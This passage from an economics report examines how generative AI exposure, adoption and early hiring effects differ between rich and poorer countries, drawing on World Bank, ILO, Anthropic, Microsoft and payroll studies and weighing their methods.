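The ranking of countries is very stable. When Murugan and colleagues replaced the ILO–NASK scores with two sets based on American occupations, the rankings were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99. This agreement is weaker evidence that the scores themselves are the right size. The World Bank points out that most exposure measures are built in much the same way, from lists of tasks judged by experts or language models. If the judges overrate what AI can do in an office, all the measures will probably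 be too high.

Women are more exposed to AI than men in 126 of the 138 countries with reliable data for both, mostly because more of them have white-collar and sales jobs. In the Philippines, the exposure scores are 0.30 for women and 0.22 for men. India and Pakistan are exceptions because women's work there is still concentrated in farming and household businesses.

### More helpers than replacements

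Counting jobs by gradient gives a different picture from averaging scores. The World Bank published these shares in August 2026:

| | High-income countries | Low- and middle-income countries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs at risk of automation | 14.2% | 4.5% | 3.2 |
| Jobs AI could augment | 18.7% | 16.2% | 1.2 |

Poorer countries have far fewer jobs that AI might take over than rich countries do, but almost as many that it might augment. For every job at risk of automation, they have 3.6 that AI could augment, compared with 1.3 in rich countries. This is because the jobs at risk include clerical work, which is rare in poor countries, while the jobs AI could augment include sales and driving, which are common everywhere.

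The World Bank concludes that AI could help developing countries most by making workers more capable. The numbers support this less strongly than they appear to, because they use the same ILO–NASK categories and have the same problem with the word "augmentation". Drivers hold a large share of the augmentable jobs in low- and lower-middle-income countries, and it is not obvious how much a chatbot would help them.

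Different calculations from the same occupational scores also give different totals. In 2025 the ILO estimated that 11 percent of workers in low-income countries have some exposure, while Gmyrek and colleagues put the share at about 15 percent in 2026. The 2026 estimate covers 135 countries, but many of them publish data only for broad occupational groups. For these countries, the researchers used average scores from a similar country with more detailed data. The difference of four percentage points matters little when comparing low-income countries with rich ones, where about a third of workers are exposed, but it matters a lot to a planner in a country where either figure could be correct.

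### Why the losses might come first

A worker can't use a chatbot without an internet connection. In *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek and colleagues therefore combined the occupational scores with survey data on internet access, covering 49 countries with 43 percent of the world's employment. Where a survey had no question about access, they predicted access from each worker's age, education and occupation and from national figures such as electricity supply. In countries where they could check the predictions, 83 percent were correct.

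Mali shows how large the correction can be. About 12 percent of its workers have jobs that are exposed to AI, but only a tenth of those workers have internet access:

0.12 × 0.10 = 0.012, or 1.2 percent of all workers

In Switzerland and Singapore, about a third of workers have exposed jobs, and all of those workers are online. Exposure in these two countries is just under three times Mali's before the correction and nearly 28 times Mali's after it.

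In Mali, the office workers at risk of automation are mostly online already, while many shop workers and drivers are not. Gmyrek and colleagues therefore expect poor access to delay AI's benefits more than its losses, so that the losses come first. They describe the situation as "no buffer, big bottlenecks".

An experiment in Kenya suggests that gains from AI could come slowly even after people get online. Small business owners received an AI adviser on WhatsApp. According to the World Bank, it improved results only for those whose businesses were already doing well. Owners of weaker businesses tended to follow generic advice that didn't suit them, and their results got worse.

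The case for early losses is less convincing. The surveys measure whether workers have internet access, often at home, but employers decide whether to automate. A records clerk with a smartphone counts as connected even if her office keeps everything on paper. Under the break-even rule described earlier, low wages and small workloads can also make automation unprofitable where it is technically possible. Internet access therefore removes only one of several obstacles to displacement. Hiring data since ChatGPT's release have so far shown smaller declines outside the rich countries.

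Lack of internet access also affects a smaller share of augmentable jobs than Mali's example suggests. Of the 442 million such jobs in the 49 countries, 67 million, or 15 percent, belong to people who are offline. People in the other 85 percent already have the connection they need to use AI. Gmyrek and colleagues think the true gap in access is larger, because many low-income countries lack good data. But their surveys of Mali and its West African neighbours date from 2021, and more people there have probably come online since.

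The prediction that losses will come before gains fits the poorest countries best, but fewer than 3 percent of workers in low-income countries have jobs at risk of automation. In most middle-income countries, whether losses or gains come first probably depends more on what employers do than on who has an internet connection.

### Office careers that may never open

Even if few clerks lose their jobs, AI could prevent new clerical jobs from appearing. As today's rich countries grew, such jobs brought many women and young people into paid work. Gmyrek and colleagues warn that by the time employers in poor countries need this work done, AI may do much of it. They call this a "white-collar bypass" and compare it to premature deindustrialization.

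Suppose clerks would have grown from 1 percent to 4 percent of a country's workers over 30 years, but with AI they reach only 2 percent. If the country has ten million workers at the end, it has 200,000 fewer clerical jobs than it would have had without AI. Nobody was dismissed and clerical employment rose throughout, so to detect the loss, one would have to compare the country with others that had the same income before AI, as Rodrik did for manufacturing.

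Poorer countries might be giving up a source of jobs and growth. According to the World Bank, the sectors most exposed to AI increased their share of employment in low- and middle-income countries between 2012 and 2023, while the share of the least exposed sectors fell. In Kenya, finance, professional services, and information and communications provided 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of growth between 2006 and 2019.

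These figures mostly describe the period before generative AI, so they can't show whether the path is closing. The warning also depends on employers using AI mainly to do without clerks. Gmyrek and colleagues mention that AI could instead let less experienced people do work that used to require an expert. A clinic that can't find a trained accountant might then hire a school leaver to do the accounts with AI. That would create an office job, although probably not one that leads to becoming an accountant in the traditional way.

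In Senegal, 30 percent of workers in the richest fifth of households have exposed jobs, compared with 6 percent in the poorest fifth. If the path does close, the immediate losses would therefore fall mostly on families that are well off by local standards, while poorer families would lose the chance that their children might join them.

### The same job title, different work

All the national figures so far assume that people with the same job title do the same work everywhere. To test this, Gmyrek and colleagues used two surveys of what workers do in their jobs. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) covers mostly richer countries, and the World Bank's STEP survey covers towns and cities in low- and middle-income ones. Together they gave usable data for 46 countries.

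The questions include how often people read manuals or reports, and how often they think for half an hour or more to solve a problem. The researchers combined such answers into a measure of non-routine analytical tasks, which AI is best placed to help with. At the same level of exposure to AI, workers in middle-income countries did fewer of these tasks, did more routine manual work and used computers less than workers in high-income countries. A secretary in a middle-income country, for example, might spend less of the day drafting letters and more of it carrying files and stamping forms.

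Gmyrek and colleagues then estimated how exposure relates to task content across all 46 countries and used the result to recalculate each country's score. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell sharply in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose. The adjusted scores follow national income more closely than the originals, so the gap between rich and poor countries is wider than it appears from job titles. Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025) had reached a similar conclusion with a different exposure measure.

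The analytical scores for poorer countries are indirect estimates. STEP and PIAAC record answers on different scales, and on average 38 percent of people in STEP didn't answer the questions about reading. The researchers therefore used the relationship between computer use and analytical tasks in richer countries to predict analytical tasks in STEP from computer use alone. This method will miss difficult analysis done on paper, for example by an accountant. However, earlier checks by Caunedo and colleagues found that such predictions agree well with the answers people did give. The STEP surveys also date from 2012 to 2016, while the newest PIAAC data are from 2023. Some of the gap between richer and poorer countries may have closed since the STEP surveys, as offices in poorer countries bought computers.

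Murugan and colleagues didn't make this correction. They suggest that the broad job groups in their employment data may cause more error than differences between, for example, lawyers in two countries. One group contains both lawyers and musicians, so a country with many musicians and few lawyers gets the same score for that group as a country with the opposite mix.

The task correction also weakens the prediction that losses will come before gains. If clerks in poorer countries spend more of their time handling paper, AI can take over less of their work, and their internet access matters less. Employers would have to digitize their records first, and ordinary software might then eliminate some of the jobs. But the correction also reduces the possible gains, because workers with few analytical tasks have less use for a tool that helps with analysis. It suggests that AI's effects in poorer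 countries will be smaller and probably slower, but not whether losses or gains will come first.

### Exposure through money sent home

AI could also affect countries through remittances, the money that workers abroad send to their families. If AI reduced these workers' earnings, their families' income would fall, even in places where nobody uses AI. Murugan and colleagues measured this kind of exposure by combining national scores with estimates of where each country's remittances come from.

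Tajikistan received remittances equal to 48 percent of its GDP in 2024. Russia was the source of 79 percent of the money in 2021, the latest year with a breakdown. Tajikistan's exposure score is 0.222, lower than in about four-fifths of countries, while Russia's is 0.298. Counting remittances raises Tajikistan's score to 0.300. The same adjustment raises the scores of 18 of the 19 countries where remittances exceed 10 percent of GDP. Remittances are about a quarter of GDP in Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, and more than 80 percent of the money comes from the United States.

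The score of 0.300 appears to be an average for the countries that Tajikistan's remittances come from, so it describes those remittances more than the whole economy. Averaging the scores for domestic income (0.222) and remittances (0.300), weighted by the size of each, gives about 0.25, which is higher than the domestic score but still well below Russia's.

A larger problem is that the method gives migrants the average exposure of everybody in the host country. Russia's score is fairly high because it has many office workers. If the Tajiks there mostly work on building sites, AI threatens their jobs much less than the score implies. The same goes for a Honduran who cleans offices in Houston, although she could lose work if the companies in those offices need fewer people. AI would therefore probably affect most migrants later and less than it affects the host country's office workers. Exposure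 can also help migrants, who might earn more and send more home if AI makes the host country richer.

The timing would still depend on what happens in Russia or the United States. Better internet access in Tajikistan would neither speed up nor slow a fall in remittances. In this respect, families who live on money from abroad are in a similar position to call-centre agents with foreign customers.

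### What the scores leave out about timing

The formula for national exposure uses data on workers and task scores, but doesn't include timing. Murugan and colleagues found that national exposure predicts how much people in a country use Claude, ChatGPT and other AI tools. But after they accounted for income and the share of white-collar workers, exposure added almost nothing to the prediction.

Differences in use are much larger than differences in exposure. According to the World Bank, an internet user in a high-income country is 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, while exposure is three times as high. If use were proportional to exposure, other factors, such as skills, money and how well firms are run, would have to explain the remaining twelvefold difference. The gap would be larger still if the comparison included people without internet access.

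The scores will change as AI improves. An index based on present tasks also omits occupations that AI creates, and it treats every task as separate, whereas Murugan and colleagues cite research on work in which one step depends on another. If AI can do nine of a claims clerk's ten tasks but makes serious mistakes in the tenth, the insurer may keep all its clerks for years. It might then dismiss many of them within months of AI becoming reliable at the tenth, although the average score would have risen only a little.

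Exposure scores also don't account for who decides whether to automate. A customer service agent in Manila has the same score whether she answers calls for an American bank or a Philippine one, even though the American bank may automate years earlier.

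## How quickly people and firms in each income group have taken up AI

A customer service agent in Manila has the same exposure score whether she uses AI on every call, only at home, or never. Economists estimate actual use from AI companies' records, web traffic and device data, and surveys of people and firms. Depending on the source, richer countries appear to use AI anywhere from less than twice to 36 times as much as poorer ones. The estimates differ mostly because they count different things.

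### Conversations with Claude and ChatGPT

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, used a sample of one million conversations from August 2025 to find out where people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They gave each country a score:

index = share of Claude use / share of people aged 15 to 64

A country scores 1 if its share of Claude conversations equals its share of working-age people. India had 7.2 percent of the conversations and a score of 0.27, which implies about 26.7 percent of the working-age people in the calculation (7.2 / 26.7 = 0.27). But India has less than a fifth of the world's working-age people, so the calculation seems to leave out some countries, probably including China, where Anthropic doesn't operate. With the whole world included, India would score nearly 0.4. Other countries' scores would rise in the same proportion, so comparisons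 between them still hold. Per working-age person, Singapore (4.57) used Claude 17 times as much as India and 23 times as much as Nigeria (0.2).

The gap between income groups is smaller. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* reports that, in data Anthropic (2026) collected in November 2025, the index averaged 2.02 in high-income countries, about four times the middle-income average. The World Bank left out low-income countries because they had too few conversations. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) points out that income predicts use less well within each group, and hardly at all among middle-income countries. The index therefore supports the idea that high-income countries are ahead, but it doesn't help much in predicting which middle-income country comes next.

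The index counts conversations, so one programmer who opens fifty chats a day counts as much as fifty people who open one each. It excludes other chatbots and companies that build Claude into their own software through an API, such as a bank that has Claude answer customers' emails. Appel and colleagues had no country data for API traffic. This is a serious gap for studying jobs because 77 percent of API use followed an automation pattern, in which the user hands over a task more or less whole, compared with about half of use on Claude's website.

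In June, Anthropic (2026) changed how it collects the data. Earlier releases each covered one week, while the new one samples conversations every day and includes Cowork, a product people use for longer tasks. Anthropic updated its country dashboard at the same time, but changes in a country's score since February may reflect the new method as well as changes in use.

OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) compares how much countries use ChatGPT's "thinking capabilities" for complex, multi-step work. Among more than 70 countries with the highest ChatGPT use, some used these capabilities three times as much per person as others, and income alone didn't explain the difference. Since the comparison covers only countries that already use ChatGPT a lot, it probably excludes most low-income ones and understates the worldwide gap. OpenAI released the figures alongside new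 initiatives for governments, so it has a reason to stress how far behind some countries are.

### How many people use AI at all

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) counts people rather than conversations. It defines a user as anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft bases its estimates on anonymized records of device activity, corrected for its share of each country's market, for internet access and for population. The estimates cover 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

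Microsoft divides countries into the Global North, which is roughly the rich countries, and the Global South, but doesn't report averages by income group. The figures for the second quarter of 2026 are from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

| Share of working-age people using AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
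|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Difference, percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

The share of people using AI grew by 26 percent in the North and 24 percent in the South over the whole period, so the ratio between the two has barely changed. Measured in percentage points, use grew more than twice as fast in the North, and Microsoft describes the gap as widening.

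The gap can also be measured in years, the method Comin, Hobijn and Rovito used for older technologies. The South's usage rate rose by 3.1 percentage points in about a year. At that pace, it will reach the North's 2025 level of 22.9 percent in the second half of 2028, about three years after the North did. If the rate instead keeps growing by 24 percent a year, the lag is closer to two and a half years.

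That lag describes middle-income countries much better than low-income ones, because only about a tenth of the South's people live in low-income countries. Even if nobody in those countries used AI, the average for the rest of the South would be only about 18 percent. According to an earlier edition of Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, fewer than 10 percent of working-age people used AI in some of the least developed countries of Africa and Asia. At the South's present pace, a country at 5 percent would need almost six years to reach 22.9 percent, and it might well take longer.

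AI use also varies widely among countries of similar income. In the second quarter, 64.3 percent of working-age people in Singapore used AI, compared with only 33.0 percent in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are. Thailand, an upper-middle-income country, was at 13.4 percent, below the average for the South, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate, probably the 73.3 percent reported by RYT9. 凤凰网 gives 70.1 percent, but that was the previous quarter's figure.

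### Visits to websites

Before AI companies released data by country, web traffic was the best evidence of AI adoption. Liu and Wang, cited in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026), found that low-income countries accounted for less than 1 percent of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024. These countries had about 9 percent of the world's people, so their visits per person were at most about a ninth of the world average.

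Middle-income countries generated half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, though they have about three-quarters of the world's people. High-income countries have about a sixth of the population and generated most of the other half, so their traffic per person was between four and five times as high as in middle-income countries. This is close to the fourfold gap in Claude use in November 2025, but the two figures come from different products and can't be used to judge whether the gap has changed.

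Traffic data miss people who use AI through a phone app, a messaging service or office software, and they count visits rather than people. They can also place VPN users in the wrong country, because a VPN disguises where a user is. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* suggests that VPNs may explain an unusually high score for Seychelles in Anthropic's data.

It is now easier to see why estimates of the gap range so widely:

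| Measure | Groups compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| People who used any generative AI (Microsoft) | Global North and South | 1.8 times |
| Claude conversations per working-age person (World Bank, from Anthropic's data) | High- and middle-income countries | About 4 times |
| Internet users who use ChatGPT (World Bank) | High- and low-income countries | 36 times |

The groups differ between rows, and low-income countries make a large difference only in the last row. One of the first two rows also measures how many people use AI, while the other measures how much they use it. If twice as many people in rich countries use AI and each of them uses it twice as much, the gap in conversations is fourfold. Part of the gap for Claude may also reflect who its customers are. Claude's customers have historically included more software engineers than other chatbots' users have, according to *Aggregate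 Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Fan and Nguyen (2026).

### What people use AI for

Much of the AI use in poorer countries is for schoolwork. Daepp and Slaughter studied 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. An AI model labeled each conversation by purpose, such as paid work, schooling or leisure, and its labels matched those of human judges about as often as the judges' labels matched each other. Schooling made up a larger share of conversations in poorer countries (a correlation of −0.64 with income per person), while leisure was more common in richer countries (0.69).

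Paid work and job-hunting also made up a somewhat larger share of use in poorer countries (−0.38), so people there don't seem to use AI less seriously. But these are shares of a much smaller total. The sample includes only people with at least five conversations on one chatbot, and it dates from 2024, a long time ago for this technology. Still, where students account for much of the use, any effect on jobs would come later, if those students become more productive workers or find that employers no longer need beginners.

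Programming is an unusually common work use of AI outside the rich countries. Appel and colleagues found that coding made up more than half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. India's large software industry, which sells mostly to foreign clients, is a likely reason. In countries with little Claude use, people were also more likely to delegate whole tasks, even after the researchers accounted for the mix of tasks. This could be an early sign of automation, or the first users in any country could be programmers and enthusiasts who trust the software more.

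### A small professional group, or many students?

Fan and Nguyen tried to measure how far AI use extends down the wage scale. They matched each of Anthropic's conversations to an occupation and compared occupations' shares of AI use with their shares of employment. Their concentration index is 0 if AI use is spread across the wage scale in proportion to employment, and approaches 1 if all of it is in the best-paid occupations. High-income countries average 0.4 to 0.5, with the United States at 0.49, while Tanzania scores 0.98. Fan and Nguyen conclude that in developing economies virtually all the value of AI arises within "a small professional enclave".

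Some of this difference comes from the arithmetic. If the best-paid group in a country does all the AI-assisted work, the standard formula for such an index gives 1 minus that group's share of employment. Suppose only professionals use AI in two countries, and they use it in the same way in both. The country where they are 25 percent of workers scores 0.75, and the country where they are 5 percent scores 0.95. In Tanzania, fewer than 5 percent of workers are professionals. Its score therefore shows that the work Tanzanians use AI for is very different from the work most Tanzanians do, but it doesn't show that AI use is more confined to professionals in Tanzania than in the United States.

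The data also show only what a conversation is about, not who is having it. In Anthropic's June survey of about 9,700 Claude users, managers were 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks were only 4 percent of sessions. Presumably the managers were using Claude to write code or draft reports. This may also explain why the World Bank found surprisingly little use among managers.

The same problem could exaggerate the importance of professionals in poorer countries. In Fan and Nguyen's data, helping students with coursework counts as teachers' work, so a teenager in Kampala who asks Claude to explain photosynthesis may appear as an education professional. The World Bank reports that information technology accounts for 48 percent of Claude use in middle-income countries and teaching for 24 percent, and it takes the teaching figure as a sign that teachers are adopting AI. More than half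 of teachers in many of these countries do report using it. But given how common schoolwork was in the Copilot data, some of that 24 percent probably comes from students.

Fan and Nguyen also report that AI use is broadening. Worldwide, the average wage of the occupations that people use Claude for fell by 5.5 percent in 13 months, as use spread from software to education, sales and office work. The evidence for individual countries is weaker. The concentration index fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November 2025 and in 53 of 110, still less than half, over the next three months. Fan and Nguyen acknowledge that Claude's customers were becoming more varied at the time, which could lower the index even if AI use in the wider economy had not changed.

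There is hardly any AI use to measure in the poorest countries. Anthropic's sample from one week in February 2026 had about 805,000 conversations that could be assigned to a country. Of the 176 countries, 59 had too few conversations to break down by task, with 4,236 between them, or an average of about 72 each.

### Language, connections and skills

Language affects both how many people use AI and what they can do with it. Daepp and Slaughter found that people in Asia and Africa used English with the chatbot far more than one would expect from the languages spoken there, especially where AI models worked poorly in the local language. People who write good English can avoid this problem, but that favours educated people who already have office jobs.

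Misra and colleagues, cited by Daepp and Slaughter, estimate that countries whose main languages are common in AI training data have about twice the adoption rate of other countries. But they also estimate that adoption in countries whose main languages are rare in the data is only about 20 percent lower than expected from income, internet access and demographics. So most of the twofold gap reflects other disadvantages that these countries tend to have. Malawi and Laos are among the countries where Microsoft found lower use even after adjusting for such factors.

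Fan and Nguyen found that AI use was more likely to spread beyond well-paid occupations in countries where English is an official language. They suggest this is because the models have more information about the laws, forms and institutions of countries where people write about them in English. They don't think the reason is that people elsewhere can't chat with the models, which now handle dozens of languages. For example, a chatbot might answer a bookkeeper in Mozambique in fluent Portuguese but give the wrong tax rule.

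This barrier can fall quickly when developers have a reason to lower it. South Korea's adoption rate rose from 30.7 percent in late 2025 to 40.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and Microsoft attributes much of the earlier growth to the release of GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean. In Japan, which had a similar surge, OpenAI's models answered about 50 percent of questions correctly on a general knowledge test in 2023 and about 80 percent in 2024. But other things changed at the same time, including government policy in Japan. Developers also have much wealthier customers and much more online text in Korean and Japanese than in Hausa or Lao.

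Internet access and skills account for a large part of the gap in AI use between North and South. In the data Microsoft uses, 90.1 percent of people in the North and 65.7 percent in the South have internet access. Dividing the first-quarter adoption rates by these figures suggests that about 31 percent of internet users in the North and 23 percent in the South use AI, which lowers the ratio between the two from 1.8 to 1.3. This is only a rough check, because Microsoft already uses internet access to calculate its adoption rates.

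It suggests that getting people online would close more than half of the gap for the average country in the South. In low-income countries it clearly wouldn't, because the 36-fold difference in ChatGPT use is among people who already have internet access. Slow or expensive connections, a lack of digital skills and a lack of jobs in which a chatbot is useful may explain some of the remaining gap. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds poor data, management and institutions as obstacles for firms. It recommends cheap AI tools for specific tasks in local languages, instead of large general models.

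### Why firms in developing countries can both match and trail American ones

Business surveys bear more directly on jobs, since employers decide whom to hire. The *World Development Report 2026* states that AI adoption by firms in developing countries has matched the rate in the United States, which seems to contradict its other statement that developing countries still lag behind.

The survey of the United States and six developing countries covers only formal firms, which are a small part of the economy in poorer countries. In a hypothetical example, 40 percent of formal firms use AI in both a rich and a poor country, but formal firms employ 80 percent of workers in the rich country and 15 percent in the poor one. If adopters are of average size, formal firms that use AI employ 32 percent of all workers in the rich country and 6 percent in the poor one. The six developing countries also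 can't represent the more than one hundred low- and middle-income countries, and firms in the poorest countries may be far behind those in the survey.

Adoption rates also depend on how adoption is defined, because even a manager's occasional use of a chatbot can make a firm count as a user. Such use costs little or nothing and needs no new equipment, so it isn't surprising that firms in Nairobi and Nebraska do it about equally often. But American firms in the survey were more than twice as likely to use agents, automated workflows or similarly advanced AI.

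Formal firms in some developing countries have caught up with those in richer countries in trying AI, but not in building it into their work. Most workers in these developing countries don't work for formal firms.

Deeper uses of AI matter much more for employment than casual use. Fan and Nguyen cite surveys by Yotzov and colleagues in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, in which most firms reported no measurable effect of AI on employment or productivity so far. If that is typical of rich countries where AI use is already common, casual use by firms in Kenya or Indonesia is unlikely to be displacing many people.

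Surveys of workers can give higher figures for AI use than other methods. Appel and colleagues cite a Gallup poll in which 40 percent of American employees said they used AI at work in 2025, while Microsoft estimated that 28.3 percent of working-age Americans used it for any purpose late that year. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because Gallup asked only people with jobs, who may use AI more than other adults do. Its question also wasn't limited to generative AI, and someone who used AI a few times in a year may say yes without having used it in the period Microsoft measured. A country can therefore appear to be ahead of another only because its figure comes from a poll and the other's comes from device data.

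### How AI compares with earlier technologies

AI arrived almost everywhere at nearly the same time, unlike any of the older technologies in the historical data. The exceptions are mostly places where a company doesn't offer its service, as with Claude in China, or where people lack the electricity and internet connections to use any AI. Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed for AI, so AI can arrive in a country and still be available only in its capital.

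AI has also spread quickly within countries. Appel and colleagues note that AI reached in two years the adoption rate that the internet took around five years to reach. But Microsoft's figures show that adoption in the North has stayed at 1.8 times the South's for more than a year, which is more like the persistent gaps in older technologies than a brief delay.

Whether AI fits the old pattern of less intensive use in poorer countries depends on the measure. Comin and Mestieri adjusted for the size of each economy, and middle-income countries do well by that standard. They accounted for half of ChatGPT's early traffic, which roughly matched their share of world output adjusted for local prices and exceeded their share at market exchange rates. They are still well behind rich countries in use per person.

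Use per worker is the better measure for jobs, because the risk to an office worker's job depends on what her employer does with AI, whatever the size of the national economy. By that measure, the average middle-income country is perhaps three years behind the average rich one in the number of people who use AI at all. The delay is probably longer for uses that change how firms work, because connecting AI to a company's records takes more time and money than opening a chatbot. Low-income countries are further behind on every measure, but their use is too small and too poorly recorded to estimate the delay in years with any confidence.

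## Job postings, payrolls and employment records since ChatGPT

If people and firms in rich countries use AI earlier and more heavily, any effect on hiring should appear there first. Economists have looked for such an effect in online job adverts, payroll companies' records and government registers of employees. Adverts are available for many countries, but the best payroll and register data come from a few rich ones.

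### A test in 84 countries

The most direct comparison of rich and poorer countries is *Who Takes the Hit?*, the study mentioned earlier, by Jingyun Huang, Yan Liu, He Wang and Shu Yu. It covers 555 million job adverts from 84 countries, half of them high-income, from early 2021 to mid-2025.

They sorted occupations by how easily AI could replace the workers, which is different from exposure. Three of the four had already made this distinction for American job adverts in *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI* (Liu, Wang and Yu, 2025). It defines substitution vulnerability as how likely employers are in practice to replace workers with AI. A financial adviser and an accounts clerk might both be highly exposed, but the adviser would be harder to replace if clients insist on talking to a person.

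Huang and colleagues compared occupations with above-median and below-median vulnerability, before and after ChatGPT's release, while holding exposure constant. Most exposed jobs are in offices and need more education than unexposed ones, so comparing equally exposed jobs removes many differences unrelated to AI. The researchers also controlled for how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates, which rose sharply in several rich countries in 2022.

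In high-income countries, adverts for the more replaceable occupations fell by 5.8 percent on average relative to adverts for the less replaceable ones, and the gap grew over time. This figure compares the two groups, so it doesn't measure how many jobs disappeared, or whether any did. If adverts for the less replaceable occupations had fallen from 1,000 to 900, for example, adverts for the more replaceable ones would have fallen from 1,000 to about 848. If adverts for the less replaceable occupations had instead grown to 1,100, adverts for the more replaceable ones would also have grown, to about 1,036.

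In middle- and low-income countries, the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant. Finding a significant effect in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ, but the researchers also found larger effects in countries with higher incomes. This supports the idea that rich countries are affected first, at least in job adverts up to mid-2025. We can tell little about which countries will be affected next, because the World Bank reports one combined estimate for low-, lower-middle- and upper-middle-income countries.

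The data include only seven full quarters before ChatGPT's release, a short period for checking whether the two groups of occupations were moving in parallel. Many economies were also recovering from the pandemic during those quarters.

### Which countries had larger falls

Huang and colleagues found that, among countries with similar incomes, falls were larger where people used generative AI more, had more schooling and spoke better English, and where the economy specialized more in digital services trade. The results for AI use and schooling fit the view that jobs change when a country's own firms adopt AI.

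English could matter because AI works better in it, or because foreign customers send work to English-speaking offices. The result for digital services trade is clearer evidence that foreign customers matter. But these traits often occur together, and 84 countries are too few to separate their effects with much confidence.

The Philippines' income suggests a small effect, but its widespread English and large outsourcing industry suggest a bigger one. A bigger effect in a few such countries could easily go unnoticed in the average for poorer countries. If adverts for replaceable jobs fell by 10 percent in four of the 42 countries and not at all in the other 38, the simple average fall would be only about 1 percent.

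### American adverts give two answers

In the United States, Liu and colleagues studied 285 million job adverts from 2018 to mid-2025. Adverts for the more replaceable occupations fell by an average of 12 percent relative to the others. The gap grew from 6 percent in the first year after ChatGPT's release to 18 percent by the third. It reached 40 percent in administrative support and 20 percent for jobs requiring little experience. The 12 percent average is about twice that for high-income countries, but the two studies begin in different years, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

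Audoly, Guerin and Topa of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used job adverts from the same company but reached a different conclusion in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026). They compared exposed occupations, in which people already use AI to automate a substantial part of the work, with all others. Adverts for the exposed occupations fell relative to the rest, but the gap began to open before 2022 and stopped growing after 2023. Within the exposed occupations, adverts for junior and senior positions moved roughly in parallel.

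The teams probably disagree in large part because they sorted occupations differently. The New York Fed economists compared exposed jobs with less exposed ones, so their result includes the effect of anything else that reduced office hiring. Liu and colleagues tried to avoid this by comparing jobs with equal exposure, and their event study found no significant difference in trends beforehand. But their method works only if they correctly judged which workers employers would replace.

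Job adverts are also an imperfect measure of hiring, because employers may post jobs they never fill. Wiles and Horton, cited by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them. Payrolls avoid this problem because they record people who have jobs.

### Young workers on American payrolls

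ADP, a payroll company, handles pay for about one in six American workers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a monthly sample of 3.5 to 5 million of these workers. Their August 2026 update follows employment to June 2026, a year longer than the cross-country study.

They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 instead of 110, with November 2022 set at 100). That gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Earlier versions of the paper reported 13 and 16 percent, but those estimates can't be compared directly with the 19 percent because they adjust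 for changes at each firm.

Older workers had no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 percent, so there is no sign of widespread job loss.

The gap among young workers came from lower hiring. The rate at which they left their jobs, voluntarily or not, fell in both the most and the least exposed occupations. Base salaries barely changed. The employment declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist their own work.

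If AI affects poorer countries in the same way, the first sign may be that graduates there can't find office jobs while current clerks keep theirs, a change that layoff counts would not show.

### Interest rates and the pandemic boom

In *Looking for the Ladder*, two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), attribute the gap mainly to interest rates rather than AI. Google sells AI and would benefit from a reassuring answer, but their argument is based on dates that anyone can check. US job adverts for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, when the Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Almost half of the fall in employment of young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI launched its version of ChatGPT for companies. Iscenko and Curto Millet think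 it implausible that firms across the economy reorganized their work so quickly.

They also show how a general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to young workers. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65, and for a year it neither hires nor dismisses anyone. The 22-to-25 group shrinks from 400 to 300, or by 25 percent, because its 100 oldest members turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Groups in the middle of the age range stay the same size, because as many people age into them as age out.

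Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening through June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. They also find similar gaps among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab adds that the decline starts later when they adjust the estimates for shocks to individual firms, which makes the timing more plausible.

The researchers also tested several other explanations by controlling for other features of an occupation. The table shows how these controls change the estimate for 22-to-25-year-olds. It covers November 2022 to June 2026, at firms in the data since 2018.

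| Control | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth minus the least exposed fifth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 (not statistically significant) |

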